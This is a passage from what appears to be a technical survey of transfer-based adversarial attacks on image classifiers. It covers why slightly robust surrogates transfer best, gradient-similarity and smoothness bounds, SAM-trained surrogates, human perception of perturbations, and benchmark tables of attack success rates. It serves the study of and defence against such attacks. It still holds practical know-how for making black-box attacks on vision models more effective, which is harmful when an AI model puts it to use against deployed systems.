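2. Perturb the starting image, within an l∞ budget of 16/255, to make the surrogate's representation of it as close as possible to its representation of x. Call the result y.
3. Give x and y to the target model and record its two representations.
4. Calculate the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 that they are at right angles.

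If the two models use the same features, images with similar representations in the surrogate should also have similar representations in the target. For each of the ten ResNet50 surrogates from their attack experiments, Springer and colleagues paired 10 images, used as x, with 990 images used as starting points, which gave 9,900 pairs. The table shows the average cosine in six target models for the standard surrogate, the best surrogate and the most robust one.

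| Target model | Standard surrogate | Highest value (robustness parameter) | Robustness parameter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 (0.1) | 0.584 |
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 (0.1) | 0.404 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 (0.1) | 0.074 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.510 (0.5) | 0.321 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.206 (0.25 and 0.5) | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.613 (1) | 0.566 |

As the surrogate's robustness increased, the cosine rose and then fell in all twelve targets, peaking at roughly the same levels of robustness as for targeted attacks. The gain was smallest in DenseNet121, which already responded similarly to images made on the standard surrogate. In ViT the cosine tripled but remained low, so most of the features in ViT's representation did not follow those of even the best ResNet50 surrogate.

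The cosine values are hard to compare between targets. CLIP's cosine was 0.529 with the standard surrogate, although targeted attacks from that surrogate almost never succeeded against CLIP. A fairly high cosine in CLIP evidently does not mean the attack worked, so only the change within each row is informative.

Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share features with every standard network they tested. The representation results agree with the attack results, which is good evidence for this because the representation test does not involve the target's final layer or its class labels. But the test does not rule out smoother gradients as part of the cause, because step 2 uses gradients computed on the surrogate.

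### Whether robust networks converge on one solution

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Jones and colleagues made the stronger claim that robust networks learn nearly the same features. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), the 2022 study found that adversarially trained convolutional networks on ImageNet have very similar representations, while standard networks do not. Jones and colleagues suggested that adversarial training restricts networks so much that their design and random starting weights hardly matter.

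In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) also found more agreement between adversarially trained networks than between standard ones. They adjusted random noise until one network represented it like a CIFAR-10 image, then measured how similar a second network's representations of the two images were. On a scale where 1 is the highest similarity, two standard ResNet18 networks with different starting weights scored about 0.56 and 0.61, depending on which was used to make the images. Two adversarially trained ones scored 0.93 and 0.94.

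A common measure that compares representations of ordinary images gave 0.97 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the robust pair. Networks can thus respond almost identically to ordinary photographs but very differently to altered ones, and transfer depends on how they respond to the altered ones. Even the robust pair's score dropped below 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one network represented similarly and the other differently.

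Klabunde and colleagues tested the convergence claim more widely. They compared up to seven convolutional architectures at l2 robustness parameters from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks with the same robustness parameter, and used four similarity measures to check whether the earlier finding depended on the one Jones and colleagues had used.

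On ImageNet, all four measures confirmed that representations become more similar as robustness increases. On the other two datasets, only one measure showed a significant relationship when the networks processed ordinary images. That measure compares which images each network places closest together. The similarity Jones and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the training data.

As robustness increased, pairs of networks also agreed less often on the class of ordinary images. Some of this fall is due to lower accuracy, because two networks that are both wrong can predict different classes. The accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, for example, dropped from 69.8% to 53.1% as the robustness parameter rose from 0 to 3. Klabunde and colleagues calculate that, at their level of accuracy, the networks could have agreed much more than they did. But they also note that agreement rose relative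 to the range that accuracy allowed, so the fall is weaker evidence against convergence than it first appears.

Most of the disagreement seems to arise in the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues replaced and retrained only this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks, and the resulting networks agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or the standard ones did. The representations shared enough information to support similar answers, but the original final layers had used it differently.

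These results rule out the idea that any robust network can substitute for any other, but they are weaker evidence against shared features as an explanation of transfer. On images rebuilt from one network's features, the representations and predictions of other networks became more similar as robustness increased, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. These images resemble transferred adversarial examples more closely than ordinary photographs do, because they also contain changes computed on one network. But comparing equally robust networks can explain only why robust surrogates are effective against robust targets. The advantage of slightly robust surrogates against standard targets depends on features shared between networks of different robustness.

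### People as the unseen target

If perturbations can alter features that very different models share, some perturbations might also affect people. A person is strictly a black-box target, because an experimenter cannot compute gradients through a human brain.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made targeted perturbations using ten standard ImageNet networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The l∞ budget was 32/255, twice the usual maximum in transfer experiments and large enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short visual processing. They then pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

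Participants made more errors on the adversarial images than on unaltered ones. This could have happened because the perturbations made the images harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. Flipping preserves the size and texture of a perturbation but breaks its relationship to the image. Participants made fewer errors on these control images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and they give the difference as 4 to 9 percentage points.

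In another part of the experiment, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". With a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40/255, they chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Blurring or noise would not make people favour "dog" over "cat", so this is better evidence that the perturbations contained features that people associate with the target class. However, the effect depended on brief viewing, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

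Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budgets to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, side by side. One version was perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards another class, such as "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Because both questions used the same pair of images, participants could not do well by always picking the clearer or more distorted one.

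At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose the same version 85.3% of the time. People evidently share some of these networks' sensitivities, but to a far smaller degree. They made few mistakes when asked directly what a perturbed image showed, so they were not fooled in the usual sense.

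Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to fine statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks. In a further experiment at 16/255, participants had to choose between perturbations made on a transformer and on a convolutional network, and more often said the transformer's version looked like the target class. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and participants tended to prefer images with this property. This fits the idea of entanglement, since changing visible contours alters part of a pattern that people recognise.

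People and networks can agree on an image's label without sharing features. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict the labels networks gave to many kinds of fooling image, including patterns resembling television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on superficial properties such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement dropped almost to chance. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are less open to this criticism, because both images in each pair came from the same photograph and differed only in a subtle perturbation.

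Unlike these experiments, the study in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared robust surrogates with standard ones. Gaziv and colleagues found that small perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks could strongly change which category people saw, and steer them towards a chosen one. Perturbations from standard networks did not have this effect. They do not claim that robust networks find every small change that would alter human perception, or that every change the networks predict will work.

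Adversarial examples from standard surrogates failed to fool both people and adversarially trained classifiers. One would expect both results if adversarial training removes features that people do not use and leaves more of those that they do. But the comparison with people does not show how robust a surrogate should be, and the small effects on people that others obtained with standard networks suggest that standard and robust surrogates differ only in degree.

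The overlap with human perception also limits what counts as a successful attack. Researchers normally rely on human judgement to decide whether a perturbed image keeps its original label. Elsayed and colleagues point out that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time would need another way to establish the true class. The same problem can arise in attacks on machines, because a perturbation made on a strongly robust surrogate may be large enough to make people see a different object. A model that gives the new label may then be correct.

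## Smooth loss surfaces and aligned gradients

Transfer can also be explained geometrically, by how each model's loss changes as the image changes, rather than by the features the models share. A perturbation should transfer well if the surrogate's loss gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's (gradient similarity) and neither gradient turns much before the perturbation reaches its full size (smoothness). Adversarial training improves smoothness but reduces gradient similarity, which could explain why perturbations transfer best from slightly robust surrogates.

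### One step along another model's gradient

Let g_F be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image and g_G the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. Suppose an attacker takes a small step of l2 length ε along g_F. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by

ε × ‖g_G‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients and cos θ is the gradient similarity. If ‖g_G‖ is 2 and ε is 0.5, an attacker who knows the target's gradient raises its loss by 1. A surrogate with a gradient similarity of 0.5 raises it by 0.5, and one with a similarity of 0.1 raises it by only 0.1. In the last case the attacker would need a step ten times as long to achieve the same effect, and over that distance the gradients may change direction.

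A cosine similarity of 0.1 is still far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.018, positive or negative.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) used this approximation to identify what determines whether an attack transfers. The size of the target's gradient, which the attacker cannot change, measures how vulnerable the target is. The attacker can choose a surrogate whose gradients align well with the target's and whose loss surface is not too irregular. In tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks, better-aligned surrogates were more successful, and less complex models were usually better surrogates.

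They attribute the effect of complexity to the many small peaks in a complex model's loss. An attack may climb one of these peaks and stop, even though the peak would not exist if the same type of model were trained on different data. A simpler model has fewer and broader peaks, which other models are more likely to share.

### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both gradient similarity and smoothness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues adapted it in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* to explain the success of slightly robust surrogates. For an untargeted attack with an l2 budget of ε, the bound is

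P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] × √(2 − 2S).

The terms are:

- α, the probability that the attack fails against the surrogate;
- γ_F and γ_G, the error rates of the surrogate and the target on clean images;
- S, the lowest gradient similarity between the two models at any image;
- c_F, a distance that every successful perturbation must cover along the surrogate's gradient;
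- c_G, a distance along the target's gradient that is always enough to fool the target.

Smoothness enters through the two distances. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. Its dominant eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, so a smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model. If σ_F and σ_G are the highest values of this eigenvalue over all images, then

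c_F = min over images of [ m_F − L_F(x, y) − σ_F ε²/2 ] / ‖g_F‖,

c_G = max over images of [ m_G − L_G(x, y) + σ_G ε²/2 ] / ‖g_G‖,

where L is each model's loss for the correct label on the original image, and m is its lowest loss for any wrong label on the altered image. A smoother surrogate has a smaller σ_F, which makes c_F larger and raises the bound.

The proof has four steps:

1. Transfer fails if either model misclassifies the original image, if the surrogate resists the perturbation, or if the target does. The probability of transfer is therefore at least 1 minus the sum of these four probabilities. The first three are γ_F, γ_G and α, which leaves only the target's resistance to work out.
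2. When the attack fools the surrogate, the perturbation must have moved the image at least c_F along the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate's loss curves sharply, c_F is small, because the attack can succeed by exploiting the curvature without following the original gradient far.
3. Two gradients scaled to length 1 with a cosine of S are √(2 − 2S) apart. A perturbation of length ε can therefore cover at most ε√(2 − 2S) less distance along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's.
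4. If the distance along the target's gradient reaches c_G, the target fails. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its average, then gives a limit on how often the distance is too short.

Yang and colleagues state the bound with a stricter measure of smoothness, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change between any two inputs. This measure limits curvature all the way from the original image to the altered one, as the proof requires. Zhang and colleagues use the curvature at the original images alone, so their version is better read as an approximation.

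### How much the bound guarantees

The factor √(2 − 2S) is 0.32 when S is 0.95, 1 when S is 0.5, and 1.41 when S is 0. The bound reduces to 1 − √(2 − 2S) in a very favourable case, where the attack always fools the surrogate, neither model makes mistakes on clean images, c_F equals the whole budget and c_G is negligible. For S = 0.95, it then guarantees transfer at least 68% of the time. The bound is zero for S = 0.5 and negative for S = 0, so it guarantees no transfer at either value.

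Gradient similarities between real networks are much too low for the bound to guarantee anything. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.141 between ResNet18 and VGG16 networks with standard training, and S, the lowest similarity over all images, is even lower. Yet untargeted examples made on such a ResNet18 with an l∞ budget of 4/255 transferred to VGG16 42.3% of the time. The bound suggests which properties of a surrogate affect transfer and in which direction, but it cannot predict a success rate.

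Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound, which changes how the effect of smoothness should be understood. For a sufficiently small budget,

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − βε² ],

where ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives a wrong label on a clean image, B is the largest possible gradient, S′ is the highest gradient similarity at any image, and β is their measure of how fast the gradient can change. A smaller β lowers this upper bound, whereas it raises the lower one.

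Smoothness makes transfer depend more closely on gradient similarity, so it does not always help transfer. This dependence is also why Yang and colleagues could use the same result for defence. When two models have jagged losses, perturbations may still transfer between them even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, because their decision boundaries can run close together. If both losses are smooth, dissimilar gradients limit transfer, so a strongly robust surrogate with a smooth loss should do badly when its gradients are poorly aligned with the target's.

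### Why adversarial training makes the loss smoother

Writing r for the robustness parameter, Zhang and colleagues split the loss that adversarial training minimises into two parts:

L(x) + [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(x + δ) − L(x) ].

The first part is the ordinary loss. The part in brackets is the most that a perturbation of size r can add to it. A Taylor expansion shows what this depends on. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the largest remaining term is the curvature:

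max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ½ λ r²,

where λ is the dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. Adversarial training thus penalises λ, and the penalty grows with the square of the robustness parameter. At r = 0.1 the weight on λ is 0.005, and at r = 1 it is a hundred times as large.

The local-minimum assumption is strong, because the gradient at a typical image is not exactly zero. The expansion then has a further term, r‖g‖, where g is the gradient at x. When r is small, this term can easily exceed the curvature term, so slight adversarial training mainly penalises large gradients. The result may be much the same, since Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping gradients small also limits curvature.

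Their measurements support the conclusion. The average dominant eigenvalue fell as the robustness parameter rose from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette.

### The trade-off

The eigenvalue fell steeply at first and then levelled off, because the models were already very smooth. The gradient similarity between the surrogates and several standard targets fell gradually throughout the same range. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to the difference between these two curves. At low robustness, the surrogate gains a lot of smoothness and loses little similarity, so transfer improves. At high robustness, it has little smoothness left to gain but continues to lose similarity, so transfer gets worse.

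This account also explains why the best robustness parameter depends on the perturbation budget. A very small perturbation stays where the gradients at the original input are accurate, so their alignment with the target's gradients matters most. With a larger perturbation, good initial alignment helps little if the gradients soon change direction. Zhang and colleagues tested this by correlating each property with untargeted success across their surrogates. Against a ResNet50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

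Together, smoothness and similarity accounted for 76.5% to 91.7% of the variation in transfer success on CIFAR-10, depending on the target and budget, and 68.8% to 85.4% on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success against it raised these figures only slightly. But the surrogates were trained in many ways, some of which greatly reduce both gradient similarity and transfer. These differences could produce a strong correlation even if the trade-off described adversarial training poorly.

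Zhang and colleagues found that slight adversarial training did not make a surrogate's gradients more similar to those of a standard model. A ResNet18 with a robustness parameter of 0.01 had an average similarity of 0.139 with a standard VGG16, almost the same as the 0.141 for a standard ResNet18, and similarity fell at higher levels of robustness. The trade-off is in some tension with the idea that slight adversarial training makes a surrogate use more of the features that standard models use, since one might expect shared features to make the gradients more similar.

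The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different images. Zhang and colleagues report gradient similarity only at the original image, where an attack starts. Springer and colleagues compared the models' representations after the perturbation had reached 16/255, by which point a smoother surrogate may have led the attack towards features that both models use. Measuring gradient similarity along the whole path from the original image to the altered one could test this explanation.

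### Why gradient similarity falls

Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial training reduces gradient similarity by changing the distribution of the training data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and many adversarial examples lie just outside that part. With a larger robustness parameter, training can include more of these examples. The surrogate then learns from a different distribution than a standard target model, so their gradients should be less similar.

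To test this, they changed the training data in four other ways, all normally used to improve accuracy, and measured the effect on gradient similarity. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, Cutout hides part of the image, and label smoothing moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others. On CIFAR-10, all four reduced gradient similarity to standard targets, and higher strengths generally reduced it more. In one comparison with a standard VGG16, similarity dropped from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup.

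Transfer usually fell too. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, untargeted success against ResNet50 dropped from 54.3% with a standard surrogate to 18.5% with the strongest Mixup setting, even though the Mixup surrogate was more accurate on clean test images (96.1% against 94.4%). Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother but less effective for attacks, apparently because the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness.

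Models trained on the same altered distribution tended to have more similar gradients, as the hypothesis predicts. The similarity between a Mixup-trained ResNet18 and a Mixup-trained VGG16 was 0.160, compared with 0.038 when only the VGG16 used Mixup. For adversarial training, the figures were 0.178 and 0.131. This may partly explain why robust surrogates work better than standard ones against robust targets.

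These experiments are good evidence that changing the training distribution can reduce gradient similarity, but weaker evidence that adversarial training reduces it this way. The methods that reduced similarity most also changed the labels, which adversarial training does not. Cutout, which changes only the images, had the smallest effect on CIFAR-10 and hardly any on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure how many of the adversarial examples used in training lay outside the region of natural images. Strong adversarial training might instead reduce similarity by making the surrogate ignore features that standard targets still use.

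### Better surrogates without adversarial training

If smoothness and gradient similarity make a good surrogate, other kinds of training might provide them with less computation. Zhang and colleagues tested several training penalties that do not use adversarial examples. Input gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the image. Jacobian regularisation does the same for the gradients of the model's raw class scores.

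At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds a small change to the model's weights that sharply increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The model therefore settles where small changes to its weights have little effect on the loss. Zhang and colleagues also combined SAM with each of the two penalties on input gradients.

The table shows the percentage of untargeted PGD examples that transferred at a budget of 4/255. The surrogates were ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNette.

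| Surrogate training | ResNet50 target, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 target, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 target, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3 | 70.7 | 7.6 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | 65.3 | 15.3 |
| Input gradient regularisation | 62.3 | 63.7 | 18.5 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2 | 84.1 | 21.7 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 88.5 | 12.8 |
| SAM with input gradient regularisation | 64.7 | 65.4 | 24.3 |
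| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 83.1 | 91.5 | 28.1 |

Slight robustness is one way to obtain a good surrogate, but in these tests SAM with Jacobian regularisation was best against all three targets. Against ResNet50, it raised the success rate by 28.8 points over the standard surrogate, compared with only 4.7 points for adversarial training. The success rates for the standard and adversarially trained surrogates varied by about 3 points across three random seeds, so the smaller gain is uncertain.

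The order was similar with AutoAttack, so the advantage does not depend on PGD. On CIFAR-10, untargeted success against ResNet50 at 4/255 was 41.2% from the standard surrogate, 54.4% from the adversarially trained one, 66.1% with SAM and 69.8% with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. The surrogate can also matter more than the attack. Adding momentum to the attack on a standard surrogate gave 58.4% success, while plain PGD with SAM and Jacobian regularisation gave 83.1%.

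SAM's advantage seems to come mainly from gradient similarity. Input gradient regularisation made models smoother than SAM did, but it left their gradient similarity with a standard VGG16 almost unchanged, at 0.139 compared with 0.141, while SAM raised it to 0.196. Combining SAM with Jacobian regularisation gave the highest similarity, 0.219. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with SAM behaves somewhat like the average of many models, so that attacking it resembles attacking an ensemble, but they call this idea speculative.

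Results with DenseNet121 illustrate how smoothness without better alignment can reduce transfer. At 4/255, the surrogate with input gradient regularisation was less successful than the standard one (63.7% against 70.7%). At 8/255, where smoothness should matter more, it was more successful (96.9% against 93.0%). Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, smoother models usually make better surrogates, but the benefit depends on the perturbation budget and on the surrogate's alignment with the target.

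No single method was best on both datasets. SAM alone was usually better than either penalty on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNette. At 16/255 on ImageNette, adversarial training was better than SAM alone against all four targets, with success rates of 95.7% to 98.8% compared with 75.3% to 97.1%. It was slightly better than SAM with Jacobian regularisation against two of them, though differences this close to 100% mean little. The comparison used only one setting of each method, and a different robustness parameter might have changed how adversarial training ranked.

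A transformer trained with SAM was also a better surrogate on full ImageNet. With PGD at 16/255, examples from a standard ViT-B/16 fooled six convolutional targets between 23.8% and 50.0% of the time. Examples from the SAM version had higher success rates against every target, from 40.5% to 75.2%, although the model was less accurate on clean images (80.2% against 84.5%). The standard model had also been pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained with strong augmentation, while the SAM version was trained on ImageNet from scratch without strong augmentation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual training of vision transformers makes them poor surrogates. The comparison fits this view but cannot separate the effects of SAM from those of the missing augmentation.

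### Flatness around the adversarial example

Later theory still relies on a smooth loss and a small difference between models, but applies these conditions at a different point. Zhang and colleagues measured curvature at the original image, whereas two papers from 2025 analyze how flat the surrogate's loss is around the finished adversarial example.

The bound in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) treats the surrogates and the targets as samples from two distributions of models. It limits the expected failure of an adversarial example against the targets by the sum of

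- its worst failure against the available surrogates when a further small change may alter the example;
- a measure of the discrepancy between the two distributions of models;
- terms for the size of the region considered and for having only a limited sample of surrogates.

An example that fools the surrogates only at one exact point has a large first term, because a slight change undoes it. An example in a flat region still works after the change. This argument resembles Demontis and colleagues' description of narrow and broad peaks, except that the attacker looks for a broad peak on an existing surrogate instead of choosing a surrogate with more of them.

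*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives a similar inequality for a single surrogate and target. The attacker's loss on the target, averaged over a region near the adversarial example, is at most the sum of the loss on the surrogate, a flatness term, and the largest difference between the two models' losses in that region. A low loss means a successful attack, so a flatter surrogate loss improves the guarantee.

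Both results agree with the general geometric explanation, but neither tests the claim that adversarial training trades similarity for smoothness. An attacker also cannot calculate the terms for the difference between models, because they depend on the unknown target. If that difference is large, a flat region on the surrogate guarantees little, as does the bound by Yang and colleagues when gradients are poorly aligned.

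Experiments confirm that searching for flat regions can improve transfer. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues included Reverse Adversarial Perturbation, an attack that repeatedly finds the nearby change that most weakens the adversarial example, then adjusts the example to withstand it. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, its untargeted success rate averaged 53.6% across the benchmark, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM. Its success rate reached 87.8% against VGG-16 and rose from 7.5% to 23.8% against ViT.

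Another attack did slightly better, averaging 54.7%, without explicitly searching for flatness. It averages gradients from several points along its previous direction. Flatness may be only one of several ways to keep an attack from overfitting to its surrogate. These attacks also leave the surrogate's training unchanged, so their gains do not show whether a robust surrogate succeeds for the same reason.

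## When a robust surrogate helps and when it hurts

An attacker who downloads a robust model usually gets one that is much more robust than the slight level at which transfer tends to peak. Four recent studies found that adversarially trained surrogates do better than standard ones against robust targets. Against standard targets, two of the studies found them much worse and two found them better. The perturbation budget probably accounts for much of this difference. The studies that found them worse used 4/255 on ImageNet, while those that found them better obtained their results at 16/255.

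### Robust surrogates at small budgets

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, compared two surrogates: a standard WideResNet-101-2, which is a large convolutional network, and a robust one of the same architecture. They ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an l∞ budget of 4/255 and counted an attack as successful if the target's prediction changed. One target was a standard ResNet50. The other four were robust: an adversarially trained ResNet18, two much larger networks from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard (ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L), and an ensemble that combines a robust network with a standard one.

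Switching to the robust surrogate lowered average attack success by 35.19 percentage points against the standard ResNet50 and raised it by 6.42 points against the robust targets. These averages cover eleven attacks, two of which also query the target, but excluding those two changes little. For the nine pure transfer attacks, average success fell from 54.4% to 20.9% against the standard target. Against the robust targets it rose sixfold but stayed low, going from 1.3% to 7.7%. The best transfer attack fooled Swin-L on only 8.95% of images.

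The table gives the percentage success rates of four of the attacks against the standard ResNet50 and the robust ResNet18. The momentum attack is the one described earlier. Admix blends parts of other images into the input, and Ghost randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections so that one network acts like many.

| Attack | Standard surrogate, standard target | Robust surrogate, standard target | Standard surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, robust target |
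|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 51.6 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Admix | 64.8 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 14.4 |
| Ghost | 49.4 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 14.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 | 81.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Unlike the other attacks, LGV (short for "large geometric vicinity") was little affected by whether it started from a standard or a robust surrogate. It trains the surrogate for several more epochs at a high learning rate, saves many sets of weights along the way, and attacks the resulting networks. Starting from the standard surrogate, it fooled the standard ResNet50 87.39% of the time, among the highest rates of any attack, but fooled the robust ResNet18 only 2.17% of the time.

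Djilani and colleagues tested the robustness of the surrogates themselves. Ten Ghost variants of the robust network kept an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack, whereas ten networks retrained from the same weights with LGV kept 0%. The extra training had removed the robustness, which explains why the LGV surrogate transferred like a standard one even though it began as robust.

The ensemble target falls between the standard and robust targets, as one would expect if success depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. Attacks from the standard surrogate succeeded on 2.1% of images against the ensemble and 0.8% against Swin-L, while attacks from the robust surrogate succeeded on 6.0% and 6.7%, respectively. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's standard component makes it vulnerable to attacks from standard surrogates.

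### The matching effect across 181 models

Results from a single standard target are limited evidence for a general rule. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tests nine untargeted attacks, using a total of 181 models as surrogates or targets. It uses the RobustBench perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The three defended surrogates for each dataset are the models with the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The targets are 12 standard and 66 defended models for CIFAR-10, and 68 standard and 17 defended models for ImageNet.

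They also measured each group's error rate without any attack. The table shows how many percentage points higher the error rate was under attack, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Targets | Standard surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Most robust defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
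| ImageNet, standard | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Standard surrogates were far more effective than defended ones against standard targets, but less effective against defended targets. Even so, on both datasets, each of the three defended surrogates caused more errors in standard targets than in defended ones, because defended models are harder to fool with any surrogate.

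VNI-FGSM, an attack that looks ahead along its path and averages nearby gradients, gained the most from matching. It raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 3.4 points with standard surrogates and by 17.2 with the median defended surrogate. No attack using a standard surrogate added more than 4.6 points against those targets. Benchmarks that use only standard surrogates can therefore make defended models look safer than they are. Two attacks did not follow the pattern on ImageNet, but both were weak in every comparison with defended targets. LGV again stood out because it added 89.5 points of error in standard targets with the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, almost as many as the 92.5 it added with standard surrogates.

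Among defended surrogates, the degree of robustness mattered little. The most robust surrogate did better than the median one on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, and both differences were less than a point when the targets were defended. The comparison covers only three surrogates per dataset, which differ in design as well as robustness, but the result agrees with the study's ranking of defended CIFAR-10 models, described earlier.

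The standard surrogates were mostly the models that each attack's inventors recommended, not standard versions of the defended surrogates. Differences in architecture may therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern with surrogates of one architecture.

Gradient measurements also support this. Djilani and colleagues compared the loss gradients of their surrogates and targets on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard surrogates, even when the robust models had very different architectures and sizes.

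### A robust advantage at 16/255

Awad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about standard targets. They paired four small surrogates with eight larger targets from several convolutional and transformer families, each in a standard and a robust version, which gave 32 pairs for every combination of training types. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255 with momentum integrated gradients, which follows the average gradient over copies of the image that range from black to normal brightness.

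The published averages are the targets' accuracy on the altered images, so they include mistakes the targets would have made without an attack. The robust targets were less accurate on clean images, at 64.3% compared with 78.3% for the standard ones. To correct for this, the table gives the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack, both in percentage points and as a share of clean accuracy.

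| Surrogate and target | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 32.88% | 45 | 58% |
| Robust to standard | 26.58% | 52 | 66% |
| Standard to robust | 48.09% | 16 | 25% |
| Robust to robust | 13.16% | 51 | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16%, which they take as a sign that robust models share a particular weakness. But attacks from robust surrogates lowered the accuracy of robust and standard targets by almost the same number of points. Robust targets look more vulnerable only in the last column, which measures the loss relative to starting accuracy, because they started lower. By either measure, robust surrogates worked better than standard ones against both kinds of target. The advantage was about 6 points against standard targets and 35 against robust ones.

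Against standard targets, the robust surrogate's advantage depended on how closely the surrogate and target were related. The robust surrogate did better in 27 of the 32 pairs, and four of the five exceptions were pairs that Awad and colleagues single out for their similar design. Adversarial examples from a standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of a standard DenseNet201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for those from a robust DenseNet121. Examples from a standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced EfficientNet-B7 to 14.35%, compared with 22.90% for the robust version. Between unrelated designs, the robust surrogate usually did better. For example, a standard vision transformer's accuracy fell to 34.60% with examples from a robust DenseNet121, compared with 53.05% for the standard version.

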